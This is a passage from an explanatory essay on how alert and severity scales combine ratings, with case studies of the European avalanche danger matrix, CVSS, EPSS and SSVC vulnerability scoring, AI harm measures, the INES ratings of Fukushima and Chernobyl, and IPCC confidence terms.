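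The 2025 blog post proposes replacing the Torino regions with levels of expected energy, each starting at ten times the previous one, from 0.01 megatons for level 1 to 10 million megatons for level 10. This would remove the jumps and put the five asteroids in the table in a sensible order. But a 2-megaton impact that is certain would get the same level as a 0.02 percent chance of a 10,000-megaton one, although only the first would justify planning an evacuation. A better revision would keep the distinction between certain and uncertain impacts but split level 3, so that a 3 percent chance of impact no longer gets the same level as a 95 percent chance.

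## Choosing a rule for combining several dimensions

Astronomers can put probability and energy into a formula because they have numbers for both. Most people who design an alert scale have only ratings, often on three or more dimensions, and need a rule to combine them into one level. Different rules can rank the same two events in opposite orders.

### Five rules and two events

Suppose officials rate events from 1 to 4 on three dimensions, with 4 the worst. They rate event X (4, 1, 1) and event Y (3, 3, 3). X ranks higher if the level is the highest of the three ratings, but Y ranks higher if the level depends on their sum (9 to 6) or their product (27 to 4).

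Now suppose the designers decide that the top category is far worse than the others and label it 30 instead of 4. The categories, their order and the events stay the same, but X is now (30, 1, 1) and scores higher than Y on both the sum (32 to 9) and the product (30 to 27).

| Rule | First with label 4 | First with label 30 | Can a low rating offset a high one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value | X | X | No |
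| Sum with equal weights | Y | X | Yes |
| Product or geometric mean | Y | X | Yes, and a zero cancels everything |
| Lookup table | Whichever the designers chose | No change | Only where the designers allow it |
| Decision tree | Whichever the designers chose | No change | Only where the designers allow it |

The highest value survives because it depends only on which rating is largest. If f is any relabelling that keeps the order, then

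max(f(a), f(b), f(c)) = f(max(a, b, c))

so relabelling changes the name of the result but not the ranking. This works only if the same relabelling applies to every dimension. If the designers rename the categories of the second dimension alone as 1, 5, 6 and 7, Y becomes (3, 6, 3) and overtakes X, although the order within each dimension is intact. The rule therefore assumes that categories are comparable across dimensions, so that a 4 for spread is as serious as a 4 for severity and more serious than a 3. Designers can make this true by defining each category by the response it would justify.

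However, the highest value isn't necessarily the right rule just because relabelling doesn't change its ranking. Relabelling doesn't change the median's ranking either, for the same reason, and the median ranks Y first, by 3 to 1.

Taking the highest value works well when the dimensions are separate kinds of harm, any one of which would justify the response by itself. The international nuclear scale uses this rule to combine ratings for different effects of an accident. The rule works poorly for combining likelihood with severity, because a light shower that is almost certain would get the top level. It also gives (4, 1, 1) the same level as (4, 4, 4), so an event can get much worse without changing the level.

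A weighted sum needs equal steps within each dimension, and its weights set how much of one dimension offsets a step in another. Let the weights add up to 1, and let w be the weight on the first dimension. With the original labels, X scores 1 + 3w and Y scores 3, so X ranks first only if w is more than two-thirds. With the top category labelled 30, X scores 1 + 29w and ranks first if w is more than about 0.07. The designers therefore need to agree on the distances between categories before they can usefully debate the weights.

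Sums work well for costs in the same currency and for the logarithmic bands described earlier. Otherwise, an impossible catastrophe can still add points for its severity, and several minor ratings can outweigh one disaster.

Multiplying the dimensions works well when all of them have to be present for harm to occur, as with the probability of an outbreak, the number of people it would infect and the share of them who would die. Each dimension needs a true zero, but they don't need a common unit, because counting people in thousands divides every product by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. The geometric mean (for three dimensions, the cube root of the product) ranks events in the same order as the product. Both rules fail badly when someone enters a zero because nobody has looked for the harm, since the result is then zero whatever the other values are.

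A lookup table lists a level for every combination of categories. It needs no numbers, so relabelling can't affect it, but the designers have to make many more judgments. Three dimensions with four categories each give 64 combinations, and five give 1,024. Some combinations will be so rare that nobody has experience of them. The designers also have to check that a worse rating never leads to a lower level.

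With a decision tree, the assessor considers one dimension at a time and can stop early. If the harm would be negligible, for example, the assessor may not need to estimate its likelihood. Any tree can be written as a table, so it involves the same kind of judgment, but the tree takes less work to use. However, an early mistake can send an event down the wrong branch, and the tree doesn't rank events that end at the same outcome.

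### The European avalanche matrix

Avalanche forecasters use a lookup table to combine three ratings that are close to likelihood, spread and severity. European services have shared a five-level danger scale (low, moderate, considerable, high and very high) since 1993, but its original descriptions didn't cover every combination of conditions. Level 2 meant moderately well bonded snow on some steep slopes, and level 3 meant moderately to poorly bonded snow on many, so a forecaster who expected the weaker snow on only some slopes had no guidance. *The EAWS matrix, a decision support tool to determine the regional avalanche danger level* (Müller, Techel and Mitterer, 2025) describes how the European Avalanche Warning Services (EAWS) built a table that covers every combination.

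The first rating is the stability of the snow at a given spot. It is "very poor" if avalanches start naturally or very easily, "poor" if a single skier can trigger one, "fair" if it takes something like explosives, and "good" if the snow is stable. The second is how common such spots are: many, some, a few, or nearly none. The third is the largest avalanche to expect, from size 1, which is unlikely to bury anyone, to size 5, which can devastate the landscape. The first two ratings correspond only loosely to likelihood and spread, because together they determine how likely an avalanche is in the region.

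The procedure in EAWS's *Determination of the avalanche danger level in regional avalanche forecasting* (2025) starts with a list of avalanche problems, such as fresh snow or slabs formed by wind. For each problem, the forecaster works out where and when it occurs, then estimates how common spots with very poor stability are. If there are nearly none, the forecaster does the same for poor stability and, if those spots are also nearly absent, for fair stability. If stability is good throughout, the level is 1. Otherwise the forecaster estimates the avalanche size and looks up the level.

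EAWS uses a table to combine the factors that together make one problem dangerous. The forecaster repeats this for every problem and issues the highest level. If two problems overlap and make dangerous spots considerably more common, the level can be higher than either problem would justify alone.

This is the main level for each combination when stability is poor, leaving out size 5:

| Spots with poor stability | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 |
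|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Some | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| A few | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Size and frequency can offset each other, so medium avalanches in many places, large ones in some places and very large ones in a few places all get level 3. This part of the matrix is equivalent to adding the size to a frequency score of 0 for "a few", 1 for "some" and 2 for "many". A total of 1 means level 1, 2 or 3 means level 2, 4 means level 3, and any higher total means level 4.

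The same sum fails when stability is very poor. Small avalanches in many places and medium ones in some places both total 3, but the matrix puts the small ones at level 2 and the medium ones at level 3. The matrix also puts small avalanches that start naturally in a few places at level 1, although their stability rating is the worst possible. These avalanches resemble event X, which the highest-value rule would put at the top.

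Müller and colleagues give an example in which forecasters expect 40 centimetres of new snow above the treeline, with moderate to strong wind. Loose snow could slide naturally in many places, but only in small avalanches, which gives level 2, with 3 as an alternative. Skiers could easily trigger medium avalanches in the new snow in many places, which gives level 3. The wind could also build slabs that release naturally in some places. This gives level 3 for both medium and large avalanches, with 4 as an alternative for large ones. The highest main level is 3, but a forecaster who expected large avalanches could justify a 4.

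### How far forecasters agree

The alternatives reflect disagreement among forecasters about what the levels mean. EAWS took the median of 76 sets of answers from 12 countries, most of them from a survey. Nearly everyone agreed about the extremes. For example, level 5 received 99 percent of the vote when extremely large avalanches could start naturally in many places. But Müller and colleagues found a clear majority for only 18 of the 45 combinations. The other 27 received a second level in brackets, and EAWS removed four of these second levels after trying out the matrix. Scottish forecasters on average assigned level 5 to five combinations, while Norwegian and Swiss forecasters assigned it to only two.

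In a second paper with the same title, Techel, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied 26 warning services over three winters. For dry snow, the typical service departed from the matrix's main level in 4 percent of cases. The services in Andorra, Scotland and Switzerland did so in 36 to 39 percent of cases, although the Swiss service chose its levels in group discussions without using the matrix.

One common combination was poor stability in some places with medium avalanches, for which the matrix gives level 2, with 3 as the alternative. Swiss forecasters issued level 3 in 57 percent of 964 such cases, while the services in Tyrol, South Tyrol and Trentino issued level 2 in 75 percent of 282 cases. A skier who crossed the border could therefore see different levels even where both services had given the same ratings for stability, spread and avalanche size.

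Forecasters also disagree about the ratings themselves. In the winter of 2022–23, Swiss forecasters independently assessed the same conditions. Pairs of them chose the same stability class in 59 percent of comparisons, the same frequency in 63 percent, the same size in 74 percent, and all three in only 30 percent. Techel and colleagues cite a calculation that the matrix would give two forecasters different levels about 21 percent of the time if they differed by one class on one factor in half of all cases and otherwise agreed.

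Frequency is the hardest rating to define, because forecasters have observations from only a few spots and nobody has set a percentage at which "some" becomes "many". Services also differ in how they rate stability for wet snow. Wet avalanches usually start naturally, so stability should be rated "very poor", but a few services never used that class for them.

High agreement with the matrix doesn't prove that the matrix is right, because nobody can measure the danger level or its three inputs independently. Forecasters may also decide on the level first and adjust the ratings to produce it. Techel and colleagues found that when services that followed the matrix closely issued level 3, they rarely chose the ambiguous combination of poor stability, some places and medium avalanches. They usually picked a neighbouring combination that was worse on one factor and for which the matrix clearly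 gives level 3. This pattern is consistent with forecasters adjusting their ratings, but doesn't prove that they did.

### A severity score for software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by the US non-profit FIRST, uses a similar table to rate software vulnerabilities, but gives the result as a decimal from 0 to 10. Many organisations use it to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. According to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*, the median organisation can fix only 15 percent of its open vulnerabilities in a given month.

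The inputs cover how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw, including whether the attack works over a network and whether it needs a password or a user's help. They also cover how much damage it could do to the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data and systems. Version 3.1 turned each answer into a weight and combined the weights by formula. For flaws that affect only the component containing them, the formula was

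score = 6.42 × damage + 8.22 × ease of attack

rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. Ease of attack was the product of four weights. Damage was 1 − (1 − c)(1 − i)(1 − a), where c, i and a were the weights for the three kinds of damage. If there was no damage, the score was 0. The easiest attack with the greatest damage scored 9.8. If the attacker had to touch the machine, the same damage scored 6.8, so difficulty partly offset damage. The ranking depended on weights that the designers had attached to ordered categories, as it does for events X and Y.

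Version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), released in 2023, replaced the earlier formula with a table. FIRST (2023) sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups. Experts compared examples from the groups, and FIRST used their judgments to rank the groups and assign scores. A small adjustment then separates combinations within a group. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and scores of 9.0 or more as critical. The scores are ordinal even though they have a decimal place, because the experts supplied only an order.

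The guide to version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System states that the base score, which is the one most people see, "Measures Severity, not Risk". FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification explains that this score assumes the worst about whether attackers are using the flaw and how much the affected system matters to its owner. A flaw that nobody has ever attacked can therefore be rated critical, even on a computer that holds nothing of value. Those who sort by the base score alone are using a worst-case severity rating as a measure of risk. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends that users replace the worst-case assumptions with their own information.

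### A separate probability and a decision tree

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) supplies the missing likelihood. CISOPlus' *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* describes it as a machine-learning model that estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published vulnerability within the next 30 days. EPSS estimates are updated daily. Because each estimate covers a specific event and period, the developers can check it against what happens. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports evidence of attacks on about 12,000 vulnerabilities a month.

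Version 5 followed on June 15, 2026. Its developers report in Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* that it improves on the previous model by 23 percent. They also say that Anthropic recently recommended EPSS to help security teams cope with a surge of vulnerabilities as AI speeds up discovery.

EPSS estimates the probability of an attack somewhere in the world, which may be very different from the probability at one company. It also doesn't measure the damage an attack would do. Multiplying the EPSS probability by the CVSS score does not give the expected loss, because CVSS scores have no fixed ratio to losses. The product would also count ease of attack twice, since easier attacks have higher CVSS scores and are more likely to happen. A team would do better to keep the two numbers separate and estimate the cost of an attack on its own systems.

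The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision. CERT/CC, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, criticised CVSS in 2018 and published the first version of SSVC in 2019. The tree for organisations that install software fixes asks four questions:

- Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or has anyone published a way to do so?
- How exposed is the system to attackers?
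- Can attackers automate the attack?
- How badly would it affect people's safety and the organisation's work?

The answers lead to one of four outcomes: defer the fix, schedule it, do it sooner than the normal cycle, or do it immediately. Each outcome names one action, so the method meets the test set out earlier for a single level. The answers can combine in 72 ways, few enough for an organisation to review them all and change any outcomes that don't suit it. Software makers and the bodies that coordinate warnings have their own trees because they make different decisions.

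If the SSVC tree marks 20 percent of a team's vulnerabilities for immediate action and the team can fix only 15 percent, the team still has to choose which to fix, because the tree doesn't rank them. It could use EPSS to do so. SSVC is also harder to test than EPSS, because attack records can show whether a probability was accurate but not whether an organisation was right to tolerate a risk.

Scores and decision trees are more similar than they look. CERT/CC has rewritten the severity ratings of CVSS 4.0 as a set of decision tables, which give ratings such as "high" and "critical" without calculating a decimal. The larger difference is that CVSS gives a degree of severity, while SSVC gives an action.

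### Combining ratings of AI harm

Researchers who rate harm from AI systems face the same choice of rules. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Savan Doshi, 2026) tested six small language models on 200 real patient questions. Three other AI models judged whether each answer contained any of six kinds of risky language, such as dosing instructions or overconfident claims. They rated each kind from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if the patient acted on it. For example, telling a patient to stop taking insulin rates a 5.

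Doshi took the highest rating as the overall risk, arguing that severity is "ordinal, not additive", and separately counted how many kinds of risky language appeared. Keeping the two measures separate helps distinguish events X and Y. If the count covers ratings of 3 or more, X has a maximum of 4 and a count of 1, while Y has a maximum of 3 and a count of 3. A reader can see that X is worse at its worst point but Y is bad in more ways. However, the count treats a barely risky phrase and a potentially lethal one as equal once both pass the threshold.

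The six models' average overall scores ranged only from 1.24 to 1.43, but their scores in separate categories differed more. Two of the three models trained on medical material scored lower than their general counterparts for language about high-risk drugs but higher for overconfident claims, a difference that a single score would have hidden.

However, the evidence for it is not strong, because the judges agreed least about those two categories. Their agreement scores were only 0.19 and 0.31, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for the other four, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Doshi also averaged the judges' ratings, which assumes that the steps between rating levels are equal, an assumption the overall rule was meant to avoid.

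*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) ranks types of AI harm without assigning numerical distances to severity categories. It compares its measure with the Criticality Index, an older measure from cyber security that averages the ranks of the categories. With purely ordinal data, each measure is a linear transformation of the other. Using ranks means that relabelling the categories from 1, 2, 3, 4 to 1, 2, 3, 30 doesn't change the result. But averaging the ranks still treats every step between categories as equal, and splitting one category into two could change the result.

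A later paper, *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026), keeps more of the detail. It uses 1,498 incidents from a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, each rated for the severity of ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial and environmental harm. Each kind has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description. Giudici and colleagues analyse the three ratings together, arguing that a single score would lose information about how they relate.

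The paper's method extends the Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality, to several dimensions. Environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms were the most concentrated, and the paper suggests looking at these more closely when setting priorities. But the index can be high for a type of harm simply because most incidents caused none of it, so the index alone can't show which harms are most severe or supply an alert level for a new incident.

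One way to set a single alert level is to take the highest of an incident's 30 ratings, but one wrong rating could then trigger an alert. If each rating had a 2 percent chance of being wrongly high enough to do so, and the errors were independent, a harmless incident would have a 45 percent chance of triggering an alert. Publishing the number of ratings that reached the alert threshold would help, because an alert that depends on only one of the 30 should be checked again.

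## Setting the top level and joining linked events: Fukushima and Chernobyl

An event already at the top of a scale cannot be rated any higher, even if it gets worse. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) stops at level 7, and only two accidents have been rated that high: Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, in 2011. Chernobyl released roughly ten times as much radioactive material as Fukushima. The officials who rated Fukushima also had to decide whether to treat three damaged reactors at one plant as one accident or three.

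### Three ratings for every event

Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency designed INES in 1990 to help officials explain to the public how serious a nuclear event is. Under the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), assessors rate each event in three areas and publish the highest of the three levels.

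The rating for people and the environment can go up to level 7. The rating for radiological barriers can reach level 5, for example when a reactor core melts but the radioactive material stays inside the containment building. The rating for "defence in depth" covers events in which some safety measures fail but others prevent any harm. It stops at level 3, so even the closest near miss ranks below every accident. Most events involve faulty equipment or procedures and hurt nobody, so without this third rating they would be at level 0.

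In smaller events, the rating for people depends on the doses they receive. One death from radiation puts an event at level 4, more than three deaths at level 5 and more than 30 at level 6. Level 7 requires a large release into the air, however many people die.

The designers preferred to rate large accidents by release rather than dose because prompt evacuation can keep doses low, and a rating based on dose would then understate what had happened at the plant. Assessors measure the release in terabecquerels (trillions of radioactive decays per second). They multiply the amount of each substance by a factor that reflects the dose it gives compared with iodine-131, and add the results. The factor is 40 for caesium-137, 10,000 for plutonium-239 and effectively zero for noble gases such as xenon.

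Level 7 means a release equivalent to "more than several tens of thousands of terabecquerels" of iodine-131. The definitions avoid exact limits because early estimates are rough, but the manual suggests these boundaries to keep ratings consistent:

| Level | Release (terabecquerels of iodine-131 equivalent) | Protective action to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Up to about 500 | Probably only local food controls |
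| 5 | About 500 to 5,000 | Probably some, such as local sheltering or evacuation |
| 6 | About 5,000 to 50,000 | Very likely sheltering and evacuation |
| 7 | Above about 50,000 | Very likely sheltering and evacuation |

### From three level 5s to one level 7

An earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011 left the Fukushima plant without power to cool its reactors. A week later, Japanese officials provisionally rated units 1, 2 and 3 separately at level 5 for core damage. They rated unit 4 at level 3 because its spent fuel pool had lost cooling. According to updates from the IAEA (2011), Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) replaced the three level 5 ratings with a single provisional level 7 on 12 April. NISA treated the accidents at units 1 to 3 as one event and rated their total release. Unit 4 stayed at level 3.

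*INES Rating on the Events*, a 2011 statement from Japan's industry ministry (METI), gives two estimates of the radioactive release from Fukushima and one for Chernobyl, all in terabecquerels. INES is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale.

| | Iodine-131 | Caesium-137 | Caesium-137 × 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima (NISA) | 130,000 | 6,100 | 240,000 | 370,000 |
| Fukushima (Nuclear Safety Commission) | 150,000 | 12,000 | 480,000 | 630,000 |
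| Chernobyl | 1,800,000 | 85,000 | 3,400,000 | 5,200,000 |

NISA calculated its figures from the condition of the reactors, while the Nuclear Safety Commission worked backwards from radiation measurements. Their figures were close for iodine but differed by a factor of two for caesium, which makes up most of the total once multiplied by 40.

The level rose because officials now had an estimate of the release, not because they rated the reactors together. The earlier ratings reflected damage to the cores, which can't score above 5. Rating the reactors separately would also have given a highest level of 7. If three reactors released 370,000 terabecquerels between them, at least one must have released 123,000 or more, which is enough for level 7. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan's *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident* (2011) told the public that conditions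 at the plant had not changed and that radiation around it was gradually falling.

In other cases, joining events does change the level. Three reactors that each released 20,000 terabecquerels would be at level 6 separately, but their total of 60,000 would be at level 7. Because the steps are tenfold, adding up ten or fewer releases can raise the level by at most one.

The IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) now sets out NISA's approach as the general rule. When one event, such as an earthquake, causes releases from several facilities on a site, assessors add up the releases and give the total a single rating. They still rate core damage and weakened safety measures separately for each unit. This division is sensible because people downwind receive the combined dose from all the reactors, while engineers need to know the condition of each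 one.

The rule works less well across sites because each site generally gets its own rating. Suppose an earthquake damaged two plants 10 kilometres apart and each plant released 30,000 terabecquerels. Each would be rated level 6, but a town downwind of both could receive as much fallout as from a level 7 accident.

Linked events can also be spread over time. Dalton (2013), in *IAEA Document Reveals Concerns Over Fukushima Communications*, reported that the IAEA had advised Japan to plan how it would explain incidents during the recovery work, because a long series of low ratings might confuse people. For example, someone who hears that a new leak at Fukushima is rated level 1 may reasonably wonder how that relates to the original accident's level 7 rating.

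### What the ceiling hides

Chernobyl's release was about 8 times the Nuclear Safety Commission's estimate for Fukushima and 14 times NISA's. Either ratio is about one step on a scale with tenfold steps (log₁₀ 8 is 0.9 and log₁₀ 14 is 1.1).

Most later estimates put Fukushima's release closer to Chernobyl's, but still below it. In 2012 TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, estimated the total at about 900,000 terabecquerels. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, later gave ranges of 100,000 to 500,000 terabecquerels for iodine-131 and 6,000 to 20,000 for caesium-137. With the same conversion, these add up to between 340,000 and 1.3 million terabecquerels, so Chernobyl's release was 4 to 15 times larger.

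If INES had a level 8 starting at 500,000 terabecquerels and a level 9 starting at 5 million, Chernobyl would just reach level 9. Fukushima would be at level 7 by NISA's estimate but level 8 by the Commission's or TEPCO's. Stopping at level 7 therefore gives both accidents the same rating despite a real difference in their releases. But it also kept Fukushima's rating steady while the estimates changed, because all of them were far above 50,000 terabecquerels.

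The threshold for the top level, level 7, is harder to defend. According to the IAEA manual, a key aim of the criteria was to separate Chernobyl clearly from less severe and more localised events. They do separate it from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, which is at level 5. But level 7 begins at about a hundredth of Chernobyl's release, and Fukushima's release was well above that threshold, so both accidents are at level 7.

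When METI announced the new rating, it dealt with the problem by also stating that Fukushima had released about 10 percent as much radioactive material as Chernobyl, a difference the level did not show. The Atomic Energy Society still thought many people might misunderstand the news, so it issued its explanation three days later.

### Deaths, evacuations and land

The release is also a poor guide to harm. At Chernobyl, two workers died soon after the explosion, and 28 plant staff and emergency workers died of acute radiation sickness within months. By 2005 doctors had found more than 6,000 cases of thyroid cancer, 15 of them fatal, among people who were children or teenagers at the time of the accident. Contaminated milk was a major cause. At Fukushima nobody died of acute radiation sickness. In 2018 Japan's government accepted, for compensation purposes, that radiation had caused one worker's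 fatal lung cancer.

Unlike counted deaths, projected deaths are estimated by applying small risks to large populations, and nobody can identify the victims. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the three worst-affected countries, projected up to about 4,000 eventual deaths among the roughly 600,000 most exposed people. Projections for the whole of Europe are higher. For Fukushima, UNSCEAR expects no detectable increase in cancer, but this does not rule out deaths.

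Soviet authorities moved about 115,000 people in 1986 and another 220,000 in later years. Fukushima Prefecture counted about 165,000 evacuees at the peak, including people who had left without orders. The prefecture also attributes more than 2,300 deaths to the strain of evacuation and other after-effects of the disaster. INES ratings do not include such deaths, although they far outnumber the known deaths from radiation at Fukushima.

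Chernobyl left about 29,000 square kilometres of land with more than 185 kilobecquerels of caesium-137 per square metre, compared with less than 2,000 square kilometres after Fukushima, where the wind carried most of the release out over the Pacific. Chernobyl's release was about ten times as large as Fukushima's and contaminated about 15 times as much land, but only about twice as many people had to move.

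*Fukushima moved to Level 7*, from the industry news service World Nuclear News, attributes Chernobyl's worse health effects partly to the suddenness of the release and partly to the Soviet authorities' failure to evacuate people nearby or restrict milk. Neither failure affected the amount released, so even a release scale with no upper limit would not show how much they mattered.

### Smythe's magnitude scale

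The geophysicist David Smythe responded to the Fukushima rating with a scale that has no top level. Smythe, in *Nuclear accidents*, models it on earthquake magnitudes. The formula is

M = log₁₀(20 × R)

where R is the release into the air outside the plant, in terabecquerels of iodine-131 equivalent. The factor of 20 makes the scale easy to compare with INES, because the boundaries at 500, 5,000 and 50,000 terabecquerels become magnitudes 4, 5 and 6. Chernobyl's 5.2 million terabecquerels gives 8.0, and the two Japanese estimates for Fukushima give 6.9 and 7.1.

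Smythe studied 33 accidents and found four with magnitudes far above the rest: Chernobyl (8.0), Three Mile Island (7.9), Fukushima (7.5) and the 1957 waste tank explosion near Kyshtym in the Soviet Union (7.3). The next largest was 5.2. He suggests that accidents that pass magnitude 5 may tend to run out of control. He also expects a catastrophe every 12 to 15 years, about twice as often as a count of level 7 accidents implies.

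Of these four figures, only the one for Chernobyl matches the official estimates. A magnitude of 7.5 for Fukushima corresponds to a release of about 1.6 million terabecquerels, more than twice the higher Japanese estimate from April 2011. The figure for Three Mile Island corresponds to about 4 million, nearly as much as Chernobyl. Official estimates are that Three Mile Island released less than 1 terabecquerel of iodine-131 and that almost all the rest was noble gases. Smythe says he uses the INES conversion, which counts noble gases as zero, so the magnitude for Three Mile Island should be about 1.

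Smythe argues that American authorities and courts suppressed evidence of the accident's severity, and cites a study that found elevated cancer rates nearby. But even if radiation caused those cancers, they are evidence of harm and do not measure the size of the release.

The Kyshtym figure is also doubtful. The IAEA manual has a worked example that closely resembles this accident. The main component of the release in that example is 1,000 terabecquerels of strontium-90, which a conversion factor of 20 raises to 20,000 terabecquerels, giving a magnitude of 5.6. The formula is sound, but a bad estimate of the release gives a wrong magnitude. Without Kyshtym and Three Mile Island, Smythe's list has two catastrophes in 60 years, the same number as INES.

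Smythe also criticizes INES for mixing up magnitude and intensity. For earthquakes, magnitude describes the energy released and intensity the effects at a particular place. INES does mix the two at its lower levels. For example, three accidents are rated level 5 for different reasons. Three Mile Island's core melted, although little radioactive material escaped. The 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor in England released the equivalent of 1,300 to 2,300 terabecquerels. In Goiânia, Brazil, four people died in 1987 after scrap collectors broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source.

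But the charge doesn't explain why Chernobyl and Fukushima share a level. Both got level 7 for their releases alone, so INES was measuring magnitude in both cases. They share a level because INES has no level above 7.

A scale based only on the size of the release would also miss much of what INES covers. At Goiânia the release was only a hundredth of the amount that INES requires for level 4, so the accident would rate very low despite the deaths. A melted core inside an intact containment building would also rate very low, even though it may have come close to a disaster. Smythe's scale leaves out discharges into the sea, because he knows of no simple way to convert them into effects on health. INES rates those by the doses people receive, which requires a separate assessment for each site.

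### Whether level 7 marks a response

Level 7 could be justified by the response it calls for rather than the harm done. When the IAEA announced Fukushima's new rating, it described level 7 as a major release "requiring implementation of planned and extended countermeasures". Chernobyl and Fukushima both led to mass evacuations, so on that basis they could share a level despite their difference in size.

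But the INES manual tells assessors to ignore the protective measures that authorities take, since plans differ between countries and some measures turn out to be unnecessary. The IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* page adds that nobody should use the scale to trigger an emergency response. On 11 April, the day before the rating changed, Japan announced plans to evacuate more areas because people there could receive more than 20 millisieverts of radiation over the following year. According to the manual, sheltering and evacuation are expected at both level 6 and level 7, so the response can't explain why INES separates those levels but gives Fukushima and Chernobyl the same one.

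The IAEA's 2014 guidance gives a better answer by explaining that level 7 accidents can have very different consequences, because the rating depends only on the amount released and not on the wind, the number of people nearby or the success of protective measures. It also says that level 7 does not imply a high chance of deaths from cancer. This is a good reason not to treat the two accidents as equally harmful, but it doesn't justify stopping the scale at level 7. If the purpose is to measure releases, the scale could have higher levels for larger releases.

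### Rating an accident before it is over

During the first days at Fukushima, nobody knew how much material had escaped or whether the cores had melted. The 2014 guidance reconstructs the ratings officials could have given at the time. The rating for people and the environment could have been anything from 0 to 7, and the one for barriers anything from 0 to 5. The rating for defence in depth was clearly 3, because cooling had failed. The highest of the three was therefore at least 3 and at most 7.

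In such cases the guidance allows officials to publish a range or a minimum, such as "at least level 3", and to raise it to "at least level 5" once they know a core has melted. They should explain whether a change reflects a worse accident or better information. They should also avoid changing the rating with every new measurement, because that could suggest they don't understand the situation. They should make the rating final only when they are confident it won't change.

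Giving a minimum rating is safer than guessing, but people may remember the 3 and forget "at least". The guidance partly addresses this by advising officials, if the range is still 3 to 7, to admit that they can't yet give a meaningful rating and to focus on what is being done to protect people.

According to the guidance, other countries should not offer their own ratings, because only the country where the accident happened has the necessary information. The public therefore depends on a government that may have reasons to play down the accident. NucNet's *INES Did Not Play Its Part In Fukushima-Daiichi Communications* quotes Denis Flory, then the IAEA's head of nuclear safety, as saying that the agency's job had once been only to relay information. An action plan adopted in September 2011 allowed it to analyse accidents and their possible consequences as well, but the country concerned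 still sets the formal rating.

The scale has changed little since then. In April 2018, more than 70 participants from 51 countries and two international organisations reviewed a draft manual that drew on the experience of Fukushima (IAEA, 2018). The draft updated the terminology and technical data and added a chapter on communicating with the public. The IAEA does not mention a level above 7 in its description of the draft, and its INES page still lists seven levels. *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, a page from Australia's radiation regulator, ARPANSA, still refers readers to the manual's 2008 edition.

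Without adding a level, the IAEA could fix most of the problem by requiring every level 7 announcement to give the estimated release and compare it with Chernobyl's. For Fukushima in April 2011, the announcement would have been "level 7, with a release of 370,000 to 630,000 terabecquerels, about a tenth of Chernobyl's". Officials could then revise the estimate without changing the level.

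## Stating confidence apart from likelihood: climate assessments

In the first days at Fukushima, officials could show how little they knew only by publishing a range of levels. Climate scientists have a separate scale for the quality of their evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body of 195 governments, recruits researchers to assess what is known about the climate. These researchers give each main finding a confidence level, a likelihood term or both. Scholars still disagree about what the two mean when used together.

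### From evidence to a likelihood term

The current rules come from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). Authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate agreement as low, medium or high. A companion paper, *The IPCC AR5 guidance note on consistent treatment of uncertainties* (Mastrandrea, Mach and colleagues, 2011), explains that agreement means consensus among scientists in general, not just among the chapter's authors. Agreement also differs from consistency, since ten studies can all reach the same result and all be poor.

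The authors then combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels: very low, low, medium, high or very high. A three-by-three grid shows confidence rising with both ratings. Unlike the avalanche matrix, it does not fix a level for each cell, so two teams can give the same ratings and reach different levels. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report only those two ratings, without a confidence level. They are supposed to report findings with "low" or "very low" confidence only on matters of major concern, and to explain why they include them.

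Only then do they consider a likelihood term, which requires a probability based on statistics, models or a structured survey of experts.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The bands overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95 percent is both "likely" and "very likely". "About as likely as not" means a probability near one half, and authors may not use it to express ignorance. If they have a more exact range, such as 90 to 95 percent, they should give that instead of one of these terms.

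If authors can't tell whether rainfall will rise or fall, they give only the ratings for evidence and agreement. If they know the direction but not the amount, they can add a confidence level. If they have a full probability distribution, they should show it, including the unlikely extremes, because those may do the most damage.

Authors normally state a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, and they may then leave the confidence unstated. Only readers who know this rule can tell that "very likely" on its own implies good evidence. Mastrandrea and Mach ask authors to state their confidence when it is lower.

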